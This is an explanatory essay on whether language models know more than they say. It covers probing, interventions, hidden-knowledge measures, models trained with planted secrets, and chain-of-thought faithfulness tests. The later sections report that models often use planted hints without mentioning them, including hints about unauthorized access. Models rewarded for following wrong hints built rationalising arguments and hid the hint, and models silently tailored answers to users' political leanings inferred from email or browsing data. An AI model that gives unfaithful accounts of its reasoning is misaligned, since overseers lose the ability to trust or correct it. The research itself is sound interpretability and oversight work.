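# Whether AI systems know more than they can state in natural language, and whether a formal language could bring it out

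## What would it mean for an AI system to know more than it can say?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until it can predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. A program that does this well can also answer questions, write code and give reasons for its answers. It takes in words and produces words, but in between it works only with numbers, which can hold information that never reaches the reply. How much information does the reply leave out, and could a language stricter than English express more of it? Researchers can test this far more directly on models than on people, because anyone with a model's files can record every number it computes, change one, and run the program again.

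### From words to numbers and back

The program first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. It then turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, as Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* explains. Each layer is a stage of the calculation that takes the lists from the stage before, mixes in information from other positions in the text, and passes new lists on. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a question of 20 tokens produces 640 activations, each several thousand numbers long, before the first word of the reply appears.

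The last activation at the last position determines how probable each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each choice carries less than 16 bits of information (16 yes-or-no answers). In the smallest GPT-2, the activation behind that choice is a list of 768 numbers, which has room for far more information, though much of the list may be of no use. Later runs can also draw on the activations at earlier positions, so reducing the activation to one token limits what a reader sees more than what the model can compute with.

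Still, the reduction sometimes hurts performance. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which Shibo Hao, of the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues altered GPT-2 so that its last activation became the next input, with no token in between. On one logic test, the altered model matched the 98.8% accuracy of a GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning, using about a tenth of the tokens. On a test with a large set of options, it scored 97% against 77.5%. On elementary mathematics it did worse, at 34% against 43%. Hao's explanation for the gains is that a list of numbers can keep several possibilities open, while a word commits the model to one. The model was tiny by present standards and the results were mixed, so they support at most the claim that words can be a bottleneck for some kinds of problem.

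### Reading an activation and testing whether it matters

Nobody can look at several thousand numbers and see what they are about. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen piece of information from activations. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used probes to find out what a model registers about a request before it writes anything, for instance whether the user wants information ("find a hotel") or wants something done ("book a hotel"). They recorded the activation at the final token of each of 1,600 labelled requests and fitted one weight to each number in the list. For a new activation $x$, the probe computes

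$$w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ a constant. A positive result means one label and a negative result the other. On 920 fresh requests, a probe halfway up Llama 3.1 8B got this distinction right 99% of the time, though the same model classified the requests less accurately overall when it had to do so in words.

A successful probe shows that simple arithmetic can extract the information from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this distinction as settled in the field. Activations contain many by-products. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes early studies that looked for the length of a sentence in a layer's activations, and a model could easily carry that information without any answer depending on it. The probe may also compute part of the result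 itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, repeats a warning that a complex probe may infer features the network never uses, which is one reason researchers prefer probes as simple as the weighted sum above.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers need an intervention: they change an activation and watch whether the output changes as predicted. With the hotel probe, one could replace $x$ by

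$$x' = x - 2\,\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

This flips the sign of the probe's result and leaves unchanged every part of the activation that the probe ignores. The remaining layers then run as usual. If a model that would have listed hotels now tries to reserve one, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the model was probably using the distinction. A null result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the information, which the change did not affect. Choo and colleagues ran no interventions, and they say their probes therefore do not settle whether a model uses the information they detect.

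### Four steps from activation to statement

These two tools give "know" a workable meaning. In this functional sense, a model knows something if its activations encode the information and the information affects its behaviour. Many philosophers would object that knowledge in the full sense requires understanding, belief or a grasp of reasons, and that a text predictor has none of these. Even if they are right, it is still a factual question whether a model encodes a piece of information and whether that information affects its behaviour.

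Suppose, then, that a school uses a language model to mark essays. One essay gets six out of ten. Its writer grew up speaking another language, which the essay never mentions. Between that fact and the model's written comment lie four steps:

1. The activations encode it. A probe can tell from them that English is not the writer's first language.
2. The model uses it. When researchers shift the activations towards "native speaker" and leave the essay alone, the mark rises to seven.
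3. The model can draw on it for a report. When a teacher asks whether the writer's first language affected the mark, the answer depends on what in fact went into the mark.
4. The output states it. The comment under the essay says so.

The third step requires a self-report, which here means an answer about the model's own marking. A model could describe the essay correctly, answering that the writer is probably not a native speaker, and still wrongly deny that this lowered the mark.

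Information is inert if a model encodes it but does not use it, and surplus if the model encodes and uses it but does not state it in its output. There are three kinds of surplus information, depending on where it stops on the way to the output.

If everything works except the last step, the surplus is *unstated knowledge*. The system would state the first language correctly if asked directly, but the comment leaves it out, perhaps because nobody asked or because training has rewarded comments that cover only structure and argument. English already has the words needed to state it, so the remedy is a better question or training that rewards disclosure.

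If the path breaks at the third step, the surplus is *unreportable knowledge*. The model's explanation is that the essay is badly organised, and it would be the same whether or not the first language had played any part. English again has words for the information, and a researcher who finds it with a probe can state it, but the process that produces the model's self-descriptions is not connected to the process that produced the mark. Someone must read the information from outside or train the model to make that connection. Asking the model to explain itself in logic would not be enough, because the same disconnected process would produce the formula.

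A change to the story illustrates *inexpressible knowledge*. Suppose instead that the mark is lowered by some regularity in comma placement, verb choice and paragraph length that matches no category teachers or linguists have. The last step now fails because no existing terms describe the regularity adequately. Probes are little help at first, since they need labelled examples and nobody has the label. People would have to find the pattern, form a concept of it and name it, which is where a new language has its most obvious use.

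The kinds can overlap. A pattern may have no name and also be one the model cannot describe in itself, in which case a new word would help the researcher without improving the model's own account. A model that fails to report something when asked once may still be able to report it. Choo and colleagues note that other prompts or further training might have brought out the correct labels where their models gave wrong ones.

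### People who know more than they can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell", and his term for such knowledge, "tacit", is still used. His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives examples. A cyclist can keep her balance without knowing how she does it, or while being entirely wrong about how. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, but any description they can give would fit millions of others. The British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even that likeness was only one clue among several.

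The cyclist and the witness cannot say what they know for different reasons. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that keep a bicycle upright, so at least a partial description exists, but the rider has no access to it. The witness struggles largely because the vocabulary for faces is too coarse. Polanyi also cites an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They learned to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. A syllable is about as easy to name as anything, so this is close to a pure human case of unreportable knowledge.

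Wrong explanations matter as much as missing ones. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers raised it. They mentioned attributes such as quality instead (Newell and Shanks, 2014, *Unconscious influences on decision making*). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons consult an everyday theory of what usually causes such a preference. Because that theory will sometimes be right, on this account even a correct explanation doesn't prove that people have access to what caused their choice.

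The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks point out that shoppers examined the pairs from left to right. If they preferred each new pair unless it was worse than the last, they would have chosen the right-most of the identical pairs while still basing their choice on quality. Position would have mattered only because it set the order of inspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that researchers have mistaken the causes of a decision process for the process itself, which is the proper target of introspection. The original paper had already conceded that shoppers might have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

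The point about inspection order applies less to another experiment in the same paper. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them questions such as to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably played a part, but the number who said so for each word had little relation to the number the pairs had actually influenced.

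Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, describe a more drastic method. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. In the first study participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had never made, and raters found these explanations no less specific, emotional or certain than the genuine ones. A later comparison of word use in the two sets of reports found very few differences. So the fluency and confidence of an explanation are poor evidence that it is accurate. People still seem to have some access to their reasons, since Newell and Shanks cite later studies in which people predicted the causes of their own behaviour better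 than observers did.

If the essay-marking model's later layers respond to missing articles, which are correlated with a foreign first language, then the model may be accurate when it denies having marked the writer down for her first language, just as the shopper in the stockings dispute may have been accurate. To test a self-report fairly, researchers have to ask about the feature that the intervention shows affected the result.

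### What a stricter language might add

A formal language has a fixed vocabulary, an exact grammar and defined meanings. Programming code is one example, and so are symbolic logic and the languages in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. English has none of the three properties, and it leaves a reader to settle from context what the grammar leaves open. Take the sentence "Every examiner read an essay." It has two readings:

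$$\forall x\,\bigl(\text{Examiner}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{Essay}(y) \wedge \text{Read}(x,y))\bigr)$$

$$\exists y\,\bigl(\text{Essay}(y) \wedge \forall x\,(\text{Examiner}(x) \rightarrow \text{Read}(x,y))\bigr)$$

The first formula means that each examiner read at least one essay, but not necessarily the same one. The second means that there is a single essay that all of them read. This matters when comparing the examiners' marks, since only the second guarantees a common text. Someone writing in English can leave the choice open, or fail to notice it, but someone writing in logic has to put the quantifiers "for every" ($\forall$) and "there is" ($\exists$) in one order or the other.

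The proposal to be tested is that a model would reveal more of what it knows but cannot say in natural language if it had to use a formal language, either an existing one or one built for the purpose. Leibniz and Frege had a similar hope for human thought. A formal language might help because it requires distinctions that English leaves optional, lets a machine check whether one statement follows from another, and allows new symbols for patterns that have no name.

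Polanyi's paper contains an objection to the last of these. He argued that definitions of terms for things in the world must eventually rely on pointing at examples, and that the learner must then work out the meaning from the examples, an effort no definition can replace. If someone added a symbol for the nameless pattern in the essays, teachers would still have to learn what it refers to from one marked essay after another.

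## How can unstated knowledge be measured?

Unstated knowledge is the easiest of the three kinds to measure, because the words for it exist and someone can look up the right answer. Researchers measure the same information in the model's output and in its activations, then compare the results. The comparison is fair only if both measurements use the same question and the same scale, and much of the dispute over these experiments is about whether they do.

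### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A single reply is a poor measure of what a model knows. It varies with the phrasing of the question and with the random choice of tokens, and a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City". Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore look at how a model ranks many candidate answers. Let $A$ be the correct answers to a question $q$, $W$ the plausible wrong ones, and $S$ any method of scoring an answer with information from the model. The model's knowledge of the question, relative to that method, is

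$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\,\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\bigr].$$

The bracket is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so $K_q$ is the fraction of correct–wrong pairs ranked correctly.

Suppose the candidate answers to "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" are two correct ones, George Eliot and her real name, Mary Ann Evans, and three wrong ones, Austen, Brontë and Gaskell. They form six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the model's output probabilities give the order Eliot, Austen, Brontë, Gaskell, Evans, then Eliot ranks above all three wrong answers and Evans above none, so $K_q$ is 3/6, or 0.5. If a probe on the activations gives the order Austen, Eliot, Evans, Brontë, Gaskell, then each correct answer ranks above two wrong ones, and $K_q$ is 4/6, or 0.67. By this measure the activations hold a third more knowledge than the output, although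 only the output ranks a correct answer first, because $K_q$ rewards recognizing every form of the right answer. (An appendix to *Inside-Out* uses the same two orderings but divides by ten, the number of all possible pairs, instead of the six given by the paper's own definition.) A stricter version, $K^*$, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

The researchers asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions. Each question was about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and another model judged which were correct. When the reference answer was not among those 1,000, which happened for 64% of the questions, the researchers added it by hand.

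They then gave every answer three external scores: the probability that the model would generate it, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would choose "correct" when asked to judge it. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on different questions about other people and products.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma's most probable answer was "BMW". Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Generation probability ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in three pairs, the model's own judgement did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

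The probe scored higher than the best of the output scores in all twelve combinations of model and question type. The average gap in $K$, as a percentage of the output score, was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. The 40% often quoted from the paper is the mean of these three figures, not the maximum. A smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model about four times as large, found a gap of 12.5%, close to Llama's, so the gap does not seem to depend on size alone.

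For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Most surprisingly, for 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once it was added to the list. For 7.2% of all questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%. Luck could explain some of these cases when there are few wrong answers, since a random order of one correct and four wrong answers puts the correct one first a fifth of the time. Luck is a much weaker explanation for questions with hundreds of candidates.

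Most of this hidden knowledge is hard to use. The models' preferred answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing whichever of the 1,000 samples the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. The probe can select a correct answer only if there is one among the samples, and adding the reference answer to them raised accuracy to 32.0%.

At least part of what ordinary answers leave out is unstated knowledge, because asking the model to judge an answer revealed more than asking it to produce one in every combination tested. For Llama, the judging question closed most of the gap between ordinary answers and the probe. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as what the best possible output score would still miss, but they could try only three scores, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap further.

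### Where the truth signal sits

The size of such a gap also depends on which token the probe reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely on ten datasets, and trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", earlier researchers would typically have read the last token of the reply or of the question. The signal was strongest at "Hartford", the token that decides whether the reply is correct.

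The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For Mistral 7B on trivia questions, a probe at the last token reached an AUC of 0.71 and a probe at the answer token 0.85, while the model's own judgement of its answer reached 0.66. The choice of token mattered less for Llama 3 8B on the same questions, where moving the probe to the answer token raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.83.

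An AUC of 0.85 doesn't mean that the model knew the right answer in the cases it got wrong. A probe at the end of the question already reached 0.76 for Mistral. The model had not yet written an answer to judge, so the probe must be picking up something like how likely the model is to get the question right. Similarly, a person can know they are bad at capitals without knowing the capital of Connecticut. Gekhman and colleagues raise this problem with earlier work, so they rank candidate answers within a single question, where the difficulty is the same for all of them.

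The probes also generalised poorly. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task worked on another only if both needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that needed different skills, it did no better than simple confidence scores computed from the output probabilities. They conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth, so a detector trained on trivia may measure something different on arithmetic or the sentiment of film reviews. Alternatively, each probe may learn whatever happens to accompany correctness in its training data.

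### The search for truth without labels

An earlier and more ambitious method tried to find truth without telling the probe which statements were true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called it contrast-consistent search. They turned each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and one in "no", and recorded the activations for both. They subtracted the average activation of each group, so that the probe could not simply read off which word came last. The probe then assigned a probability of truth to each text, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training adjusted it to make

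$$\bigl(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

as small as possible. The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from giving every text a probability of one half.

The formula doesn't use human judgements about individual questions. This was its appeal, since people may not be able to label the answers of a system that knows more than they do. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers, and it remained accurate even when prompts misled a model into answering wrongly.

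But other properties are consistent in this way too. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any way of dividing questions into two groups gives a probe with a perfect score. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if the question belongs to the first group and 0 otherwise, and set $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. Both terms of the formula are then zero, whatever $h$ stands for. The proof alone does not show that the method fails in practice, because a real probe can only find properties that are easy to read from the activations. The researchers therefore added an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to the texts at random, and the search often picked out which word had been added instead of the answer. When they added the opinion of a fictional character called Alice, the search tended to find her opinion.

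Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both consistency-based and supervised truth probes and found that they failed to generalize from plain statements to negated ones. Consistency therefore narrows the search but can't establish that the property found is truth.

### Models with a planted secret

Nobody can be sure what unstated knowledge an ordinary model has, so some researchers have trained models with a known gap between what they encode and what they output. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. If a probe trained on prompts without the name still gives the right answer when the name appears, it is detecting something other than the model's output.

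It usually did, especially in the middle layers. The best probing method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. The second figure matters more for the original aim, because the probe had to go beyond what its trainers had labelled. Still, these models already had the ability before the errors were added, and a model that had always believed the wrong answer would have no correct one to recover.

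*Towards Eliciting Latent Knowledge from LLMs with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes models with a simpler secret. The Taboo models are versions of Gemma 2 9B trained to play a guessing game in which they give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training examples, so the model must infer it from the hints it trains on. The researchers looked for the word in the model's activations. One method, the logit lens, applies the network's final step to an activation from a middle layer, which shows which tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. The secret word appeared among these tokens often enough for the researchers to identify it. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many separate features, also revealed the word.

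This is an unusually clear case of surplus, because the hints make sense only if the model uses the word. The knowledge is clearly unstated rather than unreportable. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a follow-up that tested Taboo and two other kinds of secret, found that the most effective techniques overall did not need the model's activations. The researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply, and the model revealed the secret when it completed the reply.

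### Gaps in grammar and in everyday requests

Facts and secrets are not the only things a model may fail to state. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, looked at grammar in 101 languages. Their test has 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one inflection, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". They first checked which sentence the model considered more probable, and then asked it outright which was grammatical. The "inarticulate gap" is the accuracy of the first method minus that of the second. The largest model they tested in each family, after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, gave these results:

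| Model | Sentence probabilities | Direct question | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.2% | 57.3% | 21.9 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6% | 54.8% | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 78.1% | 68.7% | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 82.4% | 80.5% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6.2 |

This method uses no probe, so a probe cannot account for the results. However, the direct question tests more than grammar, because the model must compare two sentences and reply with "1" or "2". A model that is bad at such tasks will appear unable to state anything it knows. Models without assistant training also showed a gap, and the languages with a large gap before that training tended to have one afterwards.

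Gemma 4's figure is negative because assistant training lowered its accuracy by sentence probability from 85.6% to 76.1%, but its accuracy on the direct question only from 84.4% to 82.3%. The implicit measure therefore no longer gives an upper limit on what the model knows. In languages with very little text online, the gap was small because the models did little better than guessing and had little knowledge to leave unstated.

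Choo and colleagues classified requests by whether they involve finding or booking something, whether they need outside information, and whether they need calculation or other processing. These three distinctions give eight classes. Probes on four models identified all three labels correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. When the same models were asked in words, with the definitions and four worked examples in the prompt, they answered correctly for 54% to 69%.

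The gap varied widely around the overall figure. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was barely one point on booking versus finding, because the model stated that distinction correctly 98% of the time. It was 18 points on whether outside information was needed. That distinction is partly a matter of convention, since the model has to judge what it could answer from memory, and the probes had learned the convention from labelled examples.

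Both studies used small or mid-sized open models. A pilot experiment in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides some evidence from larger ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote short German chat messages and later judged whether each message in a set came from a person or an AI. Across five prompts, GPT-5.4 recognized at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. Its threshold for labeling a message as AI-written was misplaced, so its ratings contained information that was missing from its labels.

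### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Since a probe is trained, it may do part of the work itself, and this is the main objection to the method.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorising. To test a probe for parts of speech, they also gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. No network could have encoded these labels in advance, so a probe that learns them is memorising. The more accurate a probe is on the real task than on the arbitrary one, the more it can be trusted. In their tests, a simple linear probe and a larger one did about equally well on real parts of speech, but the larger one learned far more of the arbitrary labels.

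Laubrock used a close relative of this check. In the main experiment, six small open models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and probes separated the two well. After Laubrock shuffled the labels, the probes fell to an AUC of 0.50. That rules out memorising, but a probe could still work out the answer from word choice alone. For this reason several researchers also trained classifiers on the text without running it through the model. Their results are very different:

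| Study and measure | Chance | Text alone | Probe | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues, is this answer correct? (accuracy) | 50% | 49–51% | 64% | not measured this way |
| Choo and colleagues, all three labels (accuracy) | 12.5% | 83–86% | 92.5–94.8% | 54–69% |
| Laubrock, person or AI, short chats (AUC) | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.83 (median) | 0.28–0.58 |

(Laubrock reports a measure called $d'$, and the AUCs here follow from $\text{AUC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.)

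A question about who married whom does not contain the answer, so classifiers that saw only the text of Gekhman and colleagues' questions and answers could do no better than guess. The probe's signal is weak, at 64% on single answers, but it must have come from the model.

For requests and chat messages, the information is in the text, and a simple word-count classifier trained on the same labels does far better than the models' own answers. Much of the gap in these two studies therefore comes from comparing a classifier that has many labelled examples with a model that has few or none. Choo and colleagues partly address this with 220 deliberately misleading requests. One asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and includes the number, so it needs no outside lookup despite the word "current". The probes got all labels right on about 60% of these requests, and the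 text classifiers on less than 40%. The activations therefore seem to contain more than surface wording, but the probes' accuracy fell from over 92%, which suggests that wording had helped them too.

A fairer test gives the model labelled examples too. In Laubrock's experiment, including 16 of them in the prompt reliably improved the models' answers on the chats in 8 of 11 conditions. Some models still ranked human messages as more typical of AI than the AI ones.

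### Does the model use what the probe finds?

The studies by Gekhman, Choo, Orgad and their colleagues show that models encode information their answers leave out. Only an intervention can show whether that information is surplus. Gekhman's and Choo's groups ran none, and the central results of Orgad and colleagues also rest on trained classifiers.

Other work makes it likely that some truth-related information does affect answers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used probes to find directions in a model's activations associated with truthful answers, then shifted the activations along them while the model wrote. This raised the Alpaca model's score on a test built around common misconceptions from 32.5% to 65.1%. Such a shift may bring out knowledge the model already had, or it may only make the model more cautious about repeating popular errors.

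To find where the information is lost between text and answer, Laubrock compared six models before and after assistant training. On average, the trained versions judged authorship worse. The decline was modest, roughly 0.1 in AUC, and varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. On newspaper articles, the trained version of Qwen3 8B ranked the human text as more AI-like than the AI text in about three quarters of pairs.

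The intervention swapped activations between the two versions while they read the same prompt. When Apertus judged who had written summaries of textbook chapters, its AUC was 0.62 before assistant training and 0.49 after the first stage of that training. Swapping activations at the words of the summary, halfway up the network, changed almost nothing. Swapping them at the words after the summary, where the prompt asks who wrote it, raised the later version's AUC to 0.61 and lowered the earlier version's to 0.38. By that depth, the two versions differed much more in how they drew on information about the text when they reached the question than in the information itself. In the lower layers, however, the activations at the summary's words did contribute to the difference. The swap also did more than transfer one version's performance to the other, since 0.38 is below the original AUC of both.

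Assistant training sometimes narrows the gap between what probes detect in a model and what the model answers. Laubrock also tested negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every model, probes could detect almost perfectly whether these statements were true, but several models answered badly until they were given assistant training.

In a final experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 correct judgements of news texts to the training data of one model, OLMo 2 7B. Its answers improved on the newspaper articles and the textbook summaries. On the chats, however, it now tended to mistake AI writing for human writing and vice versa, because some features that are signs of AI writing in news are signs of human writing in casual messages, and the model had learned to apply the news pattern to both.

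## Do models explain their own answers accurately?

A model's explanation of its own answer is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation may omit a cause, as the essay-marking model's does when it leaves out the writer's first language. It may also describe a process that never took place, such as deducting a point for every spelling mistake when no such count affected the mark. To show an omission, a researcher only has to find one cause that the explanation leaves out, and the easiest way is to plant one. But a researcher can't show that a described process did not happen without knowing what happened instead.

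Most of the evidence concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, which improves their results in mathematics, science and programming. The model generates this text like any other, so it may omit factors that influenced the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached that answer.

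### Planted hints

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the usual test of models' explanations back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). They added biases to the prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the positions of the answers followed a pattern, or by attributing an answer to an authority. The biases changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

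In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the test to two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without help.
2. The researchers ask the same question again with a hint that points to one option. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or a block of invented metadata containing the answer. Others were more worrying. One told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave the answer, and left it to the model whether to use it.
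3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researchers infer that it used the hint.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The disclosure rate is then

$$\frac{\text{switches to the hinted option in which the chain of thought mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}.$$

When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For the more worrying hints, the rates were 41% and 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Most of the hints were in the prompt in plain English, so a lack of vocabulary does not explain them either. The experiment does not show whether the models could have reported using the hints if asked.

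Anthropic also tried to raise the rate by training Claude on harder mathematics and programming problems, on the theory that a model which had to rely on its written reasoning would mention more of what influenced it. Disclosure at first rose by 63% of its starting value on one test and 41% on another, but it levelled off at rates of 28% and 20%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint in their chains of thought in less than 2% of cases. Besides omitting the hint, they often argued at length that the wrong answer was correct, giving reasons that probably had little to do with why they chose it.

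The inference in step 3 can be wrong. If the hint is correct, the model may get the question right on the second attempt without being influenced by the hint. Young avoided this problem by using only wrong hints, each pointing at random to one of the three incorrect options. But a model that dropped a correct answer for an unrelated reason and picked another option at random would still choose the hinted one a third of the time. Young reduced this noise by having the models always choose the most probable token.

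Young's replication covered 12 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and 10,276 cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option. Overall, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases, far above Anthropic's figures. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size. DeepSeek R1, the only model in both studies, disclosed the hint 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the rate Anthropic had found. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first study, and the new judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment.

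The definition makes a large difference even within Young's data. For one set of figures, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other set comes from a keyword search, and a panel of three models decided the cases where it found nothing.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
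| Answer in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer expected by the grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counts any reference to what the professor said or believes as disclosure, even if the reasoning then presents the answer as the model's own conclusion. This is probably why the two methods differ so much on that hint. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how disclosure was defined, though both methods found many omissions.

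Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, which is all that many users read. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. When the chain of thought mentioned the hint and the answer did not, the model clearly had knowledge that it left out of the answer. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a keyword count cannot show whether the model suppressed the hint or just gave a short answer.

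### Preferences picked up from email and browsing history

An assistant that reads a user's files may be influenced by information less obvious than an answer key, such as the user's personal leanings. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions where these leanings could influence the answer. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model could learn whether the user was liberal or conservative. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. The model either received a summary or had to infer the leaning from raw material, such as messages or browsing history.

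Let $F$ be the share of answers that follow the leaning, and $D$ the share of those answers for which the chain of thought states a decision to tailor the response. The share of all answers that follow the leaning without stating this is

$$U = F(1 - D).$$

If half of the answers follow the leaning and 60% of those include a stated decision, $U$ is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. $U$ is useful because a low $D$ matters little if the model rarely follows the leaning.

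In all 15 models, $D$ was lower when the information came through a tool than when it came from the user, and lower for raw material than for a summary. $U$ was higher for tool results in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation, because all 11 models that were separately tested on identifying the leaning from the material alone were right more than 80% of the time.

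The researchers then told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how that information had shaped the answer. This narrowed the difference between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the models became less open about information from the user. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning also had no consistent effect.

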